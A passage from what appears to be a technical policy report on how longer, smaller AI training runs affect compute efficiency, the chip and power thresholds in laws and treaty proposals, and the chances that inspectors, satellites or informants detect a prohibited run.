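A longer schedule saves chip-hours and, for the largest conceivable runs, also raises the amount of compute a run can use before moving data within and between chips seriously reduces utilization. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this limit. For a three-month run on H100s, they put it at about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, beyond which utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

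The limit on compute grows with the square of the training time. If a run lasts twice as long, the same cluster does twice as much computation, which allows a larger model. A larger model has larger matrices to divide, so more chips can work on it efficiently. In the simplified calculation, the best model size and the number of chips that can train it efficiently are both proportional to the training time. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time, so it grows with the time squared.

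Latency also sets a hard limit. A model's layers have to run in order, and each step has to wait for the previous one. Every multiplication takes at least a few millionths of a second, including the time to send the result, and adding chips can't shorten this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this delay makes a three-month run of more than about 2×10³¹ FLOP impossible at any utilization.

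| Length of run | Largest efficient run | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2×10²⁸ FLOP | 2×10³¹ FLOP |
| 6 months | 8×10²⁸ | 8×10³¹ |
| 12 months | 3×10²⁹ | 3×10³² |
| 24 months | 1×10³⁰ | 1×10³³ |

The rows after the first apply the square rule to the three-month estimates. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be very inefficient if done in three months but reasonably efficient over two years. It would also cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so it would probably become unaffordable before it became too inefficient.

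The example run is 400 times smaller than the efficient three-month limit. By the square rule, it would reach the limit only if it had to finish in less than five days. The model also suggests that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run efficiently. In three months at 40% utilization, it would do about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the limit. This result is theoretical, however, and the largest cluster in the tests described above had 16,384 chips.

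The estimates are also very sensitive to batch size. If batch size can grow as fast as DeepSeek's results suggest, the efficient limit for a three-month run rises to 3×10³³ FLOP. The model leaves out failures and is based on H100s with ordinary networks, though even much better connections and shorter delays would raise the limit by only two or three orders of magnitude.

A developer racing its competitors could get past the efficient limit with a longer run, but only within the time that competition allows. Extending a run from three months to nine would allow nine times as much compute. The limit hardly matters to an actor that only wants to match an existing model.

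### When a cluster is too small

Shrinking a cluster raises utilization only until the model no longer fits comfortably in the chips' memory. Each chip in a small cluster has to hold more of the optimizer's working values, because there are fewer chips to share them. On clusters of 1,024 chips or fewer, ByteDance had to reduce its batch from 6,144 sequences to 768 to fit within memory. When memory runs short, the software can also calculate intermediate results twice instead of storing them, or move data to the servers' ordinary memory, but both can slow training.

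The example model's parameters and working values alone would fill the memory of roughly 100 H100s. A cluster of 2,000 is well above that minimum.

Even the minimum can be lowered. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that trains models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. It keeps the whole model in the server's ordinary memory and sends one layer at a time to the GPU, fetching the next while the GPU works on the current one. This removes the memory limit but adds no computing power, so one H100 would need about 4,000 years to finish the example run at the assumed speed.

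Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train on loosely connected chips. MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for each token, so it needs a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does. Its larger layers each contain 512 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Microsoft AI places eight experts on each chip, so a full set occupies 64 chips, and each token's data must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. All 64 chips share a rack, so only the averaging between copies of the model uses the slower network between racks.

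An operator with ordinary eight-chip H100 servers would have to send much of this traffic over the slower network. The operator could choose a model with fewer experts, put more experts on each chip, or accept lower utilization.

With rack-scale systems, the smallest practical cluster for such a model is one rack. MAI-Base-1 took about 4.2 million chip-hours to train. A single rack with 64 working chips would need 7.5 years for that, and a two-year run would need about four racks. Each rack could hold a full set of experts, so the links between chips would not prevent a run of that length.

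### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning involves a different kind of waiting, because the model makes many attempts at each problem between parameter updates and writes each attempt one token at a time. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do little to speed up a single one.

Microsoft AI raised the maximum length of an attempt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in stages. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the longest attempts would take 21 minutes. If every update had to wait for one of these, 5,000 updates would take at least 74 days, however many chips the developer had.

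Microsoft AI avoids most of this wait by continuing to update the model while attempts are in progress. It discards an attempt only if the model that produced it is more than 40 updates out of date. Up to 40 updates can therefore happen during one long attempt, and the minimum time for 5,000 updates falls to about two days. However, the model then learns from attempts by slightly older versions of itself. The longest attempts, usually at the hardest problems, are the most out of date. Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate to keep training stable.

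The minimum rises again when attempts involve slow outside work, such as running large programs or experiments. If the longest attempts took six hours, 5,000 updates would take at least a month even with this method.

A racing developer with a very large cluster would reach this minimum first. A small cluster has the same minimum but is less likely to be limited by it. Suppose a large cluster could finish all the attempts for an update in 10 minutes if the work divided perfectly, but the longest attempt takes 21 minutes, so the cluster sits idle for about half the time. A cluster one eighth the size needs 80 minutes for the same work. It can work on other attempts while the longest one runs, so the longest won't delay the update if it starts early enough.

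Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide among chips than pretraining. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model. The generating chips worked in separate groups, and if one group failed, another could take over its attempts. Cluster size should therefore affect efficiency less in this stage than in pretraining.

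### How many chip-hours a smaller cluster saves

The failure losses calculated earlier are 7.6% on the large cluster and 1.4% on the small one. The 7.6% loss raises the three-month run from 35 million chip-hours to 37.7 million, which requires about 17,200 chips.

The next table estimates what a 24-month run would need. The first three rows keep the batch size fixed and extend the measured decline in utilization to an eightfold difference in cluster size, assuming each doubling has the same effect. The last two rows shrink the batch from 16 million tokens to 2 million and leave utilization at 40%. All five rows include the smaller losses from failures.

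| Basis for the estimate | Chip-hours, 24-month run | Saving | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batch, MegaScale's decline on 3,072 to 12,288 chips | 32.0 million | 15% | 1,830 |
| Same batch, Llama 3's decline | 30.8 million | 18% | 1,760 |
| Same batch, Megatron-LM's decline on 3,072 to 12,288 chips | 27.6 million | 27% | 1,580 |
| Smaller batch, critical size 64 million tokens | 29.3 million | 22% | 1,670 |
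| Smaller batch, critical size 32 million tokens | 25.1 million | 33% | 1,440 |

A reasonable estimate is that the longer run saves 15–25%, or roughly 6 to 9 million chip-hours. It would then need between 1,600 and 1,800 chips, so the cluster shrinks by a factor of about 10 instead of 8. About 6 percentage points of the saving come from fewer chips stopping at each failure, and most of the rest comes from less waiting or a smaller batch. The declines that Fernandez and colleagues measured would give a larger saving, but a developer able to run 16,000 chips would probably not accept such losses.

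The saving also depends on the two clusters having equally good software. Megatron-LM reached 53% utilization on 256 chips, slightly less than MegaScale reached on 48 times as many. Part of MegaScale's advantage came from changes to the model, but much of it came from engineering that a small team might not be able to reproduce. An operator that can't reproduce it could lose the whole saving, and would be safer planning for at least the original 2,000 chips.

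## What longer runs mean for rules based on chips, power or operations

A longer run reduces the chips, power and operations per second a site needs, but not the total number of operations. Laws and treaty proposals set limits on several of these quantities, so whether a rule applies to a run can depend on how long the run lasts.

### Limits on total operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds are based on total training compute, so the example run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold and below the Californian one however long it takes.

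Better algorithms weaken these limits. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 10²⁴ in two years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limits to compensate.

Total operations are also hard to observe from outside, because you can't tell from a site's size how long its chips have worked on one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data center's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, for instance by repeating some of the work on computers both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

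This method works equally well for short and long runs, but a strict limit requires very exact records. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 8% of what a site with 100,000 H100s supplies in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or 0.08%. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's H100-hours to rule out the smaller run.

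### Limits on operations per second

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), set thresholds for both total operations and speed. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

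The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilization, they would do 4×10¹⁹ operations per second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in 29 days. Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* that it was unclear which number format companies should use. At the 8-bit peak, about 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold.

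A developer that trains for a year needs only about 8,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster rule would not have applied to that site, but the model rule would have applied to the run. A third provision, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, combined the two conditions. Until the government set other criteria, it covered only runs that took more than 10²⁶ operations and also used a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Under that provision, the same model could have been reportable if trained in a month but exempt if trained over a year.

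*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several treaty proposals. *Keep the Future Human* would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and would require licenses for runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and clusters from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, has the same two thresholds for total operations, but its speed thresholds are ten times lower. The table applies some of these thresholds to the example run, using the 16-bit peak speed of an H100.

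| Threshold | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| More than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (ban in *A Narrow Path*) | yes | no | no | no |
| More than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (license in *Keep the Future Human*) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Site draws more than 10 MW | yes | yes | no | no |

### How much time a speed limit buys

Dividing a limit on total operations by a limit on operations per second gives the shortest time in which a cluster within the speed limit could reach the limit on total operations.

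| Pair of thresholds | Time at full speed | Time at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (reporting) | 12 days | 29 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* (ban) | 116 days | 9.5 months |
| *A Narrow Path* (ban) | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Treaty proposed by MIRI (ban, unmonitored sites) | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |

A speed limit does little to enforce a limit on total training compute if a developer is willing to train for longer than it takes to reach the total at the maximum permitted speed. The two limits in *Keep the Future Human* roughly coincide for a racing developer, whose optimal run lasts around 8.6 months. A developer aiming for a fixed capability might train for several years, so the speed limit would have to be much lower to keep it within the total.

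### The limit of 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the strictest of these proposals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². For models that existed before the treaty, it would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. It would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility.

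At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s do about 2×10²³ FLOP a year and need five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under those assumptions, the cluster does 5×10²³ FLOP a year and reaches 10²⁴ in two years. Either way, it could pass the 10²² threshold within three weeks and the 10²³ limit for existing models in two and a half to six months. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban on new models much more than the ban on retraining existing ones.

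The proposal needs both kinds of limit because they cover different sites. A chip limit alone restricts only speed, so an owner could reach any total number of operations by running longer. If the only limit were on operations, inspectors would need to know what every small group of chips in the world had computed. With both limits, inspectors can leave the smallest clusters alone, where a prohibited run would take years, and concentrate on monitored sites, where it could take hours.

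The draft closes some of the gaps in the American order. It defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format used, whichever is higher, so training in 8-bit doesn't halve the official total. The limit is on computing capacity, so newer chips count for more, and six B200s come to about 15 H100-equivalents. A separate limit on total chip memory covers clusters with slow chips but a lot of memory.

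Scher and colleagues use the same arithmetic to decide how quickly authorities must find existing clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Most of the deadlines fall just before a cluster of the given size could complete a banned run. The treaty text is stricter than this schedule, giving countries 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters. Because the largest sites could finish a banned run within hours, registering them is not enough, and the draft also requires continuous monitoring.

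Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because it is below the 3×10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. The chip limit is a compromise between stopping long runs and being able to find the clusters. They suggest this limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double the time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

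### Which sites inspectors could find

A limit on chips or power works only if authorities know which sites exceed it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how countries could oversee the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose this scale because it covers frontier development without intruding on smaller projects, and they did not measure what inspectors can detect.

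The example run roughly fits their description at every length if it uses H100s. On B200s, the 24-month run would need only about 800 chips, so it would fall outside the description despite doing the same amount of computation. A rule that counts chips without adjusting for their speed has the same problem.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outside observers could still find most sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners made no attempt to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records. There are also many more of them. Estimates from 2023 put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

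The main evidence for the figure of 10,000 is a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. With so few small sites, the true detection limit could be considerably lower or higher. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis, which cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

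They also treat 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10 megawatts as the same size. Including the earlier tables' allowance for cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s need about 19 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt site supports about 5,100. The six-month example run, with 8,000 H100s and 16 megawatts, is below the chip limit but above the power limit.

Scher and colleagues give similar estimates. They think intelligence services can probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their estimates add little independent support because they offer no measurements and rely on much the same visible signs, such as a site's size and power use.

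If these estimates are roughly right, extending the example run from 3 months to 12 shrinks the facility from a size that satellites would probably detect to one they may miss. Several data centers can also work together on one run, so the size of a single building may not show how large the run is. But satellites are only one source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips.

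Existing records of chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is 500 times the number needed for the 24-month example run, although those chips may not be in one place or held by anyone who wants to train a model.

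### More time for inspectors and informants

A longer run gives other people more time to discover it, but its smaller site may be harder to discover. The net effect depends on how the monthly chance of discovery changes with size. If that chance is proportional to the number of chips, run length makes no difference to the overall chance of discovery. A site one eighth the size is one eighth as likely to be discovered each month, but its run lasts eight times as long.

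Suppose a 16,000-chip site has a 2% chance of being discovered each month, which comes to 6% over three months. A 2,000-chip site running for two years would also have a 6% chance of discovery if its monthly chance were 0.25%, but a 38% chance if its monthly chance were 2%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has published measured rates.

The monthly chance that an informant reveals the site probably falls more slowly than the number of chips. Even a small site needs people to run the training, repair equipment and buy parts, and over two years some of them will leave or change their minds. The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, and offer asylum to them and their families. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively simple to set up but are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends largely on how many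 people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Extra time helps satellite monitoring less than it helps tracking and record-keeping. If a building has no visible feature that distinguishes it from its neighbors, a hundredth image may reveal no more than the first. Under the draft treaty, countries would update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days, so a 24-month run would span about eight updates and a three-month run only one. Each update is another chance to notice missing chips or inconsistent records.

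A longer run also leaves time for more inspections of suspected sites. The draft treaty permits up to 20 a year in each country, or about 40 during a two-year run and 5 during a three-month run. Forty would still be far too few to search thousands of small data centers at random, so inspectors would need a tip or a discrepancy to direct them. The United States and China would also both have to approve each inspection.

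A longer run also leaves more time to respond. If a run is discovered after two months and governments need another month to act, a three-month run will be complete, while a two-year run will be only an eighth done. Stopping the longer run would still leave a partly trained model, which might already be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when someone detects a violation, so it does not cover the response.

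A longer run is probably harder to find from the air but more likely to be reported by someone who knows about it. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. A country with good chip records and credible protection for informants would gain more from the extra time than one that relied mainly on satellites.

### Rules that also slow research

The draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms and chips. If it halted progress in both, a violator would have no reason to wait or keep its run short, as the fixed-job model showed.

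Authorities would then have to plan for runs that last as long as the chips, which can be seven to nine years. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could do 4×10²⁴ FLOP in eight years, four times the treaty's limit and slightly more than the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The halt they propose might last decades, so a chip limit based on a two-year run could be too high.

Without restrictions on research, however, the chip limit would fail much sooner. Scher and colleagues note that with threefold progress a year, the cluster size that authorities have to monitor also shrinks to a third each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 can do today.

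The fixed-job model shows how much the limit depends on research. Suppose an actor always has the equivalent of 16 H100s, running at 40% utilization, and wants the capability that the example run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP would produce today. The table gives how soon it could finish at several rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Best wait | Length of run | Finish | FLOP used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
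| 3-fold | 5.1 years | 0.9 years | 6.0 years | 1.8×10²³ |
| 1.57-fold | 10.5 years | 2.2 years | 12.7 years | 4.4×10²³ |
| 1.3-fold | 15.9 years | 3.8 years | 19.8 years | 7.6×10²³ |
| None | none | 250 years | 250 years | 5×10²⁵ |

In the first three rows, the run also stays below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so both limits fail unless the authorities lower them. The table assumes that new methods work equally well on very small clusters, which is doubtful given the evidence on scale-dependent gains. But even if the dates are much too early, stopping research prolongs the protection far more than halving the number of chips does. At threefold progress, halving the chips would delay the finish by only about eight months.

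Research restrictions also keep power limits effective. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, a 10-megawatt site will do more than five times as much work after five years. The draft treaty would therefore restrict the design of more efficient AI chips as well as better training methods.

It is uncertain how much a research ban could slow progress. Scher and colleagues think governments could track the most important researchers, because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs use only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method could be evidence of forbidden research. Small groups working on a different approach to AI would be harder to notice. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer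 alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans as a question for further study. In the example above, a ban that halved the rate of progress, from threefold to 1.73-fold a year, would delay the earliest finish from 6 years to about 11.
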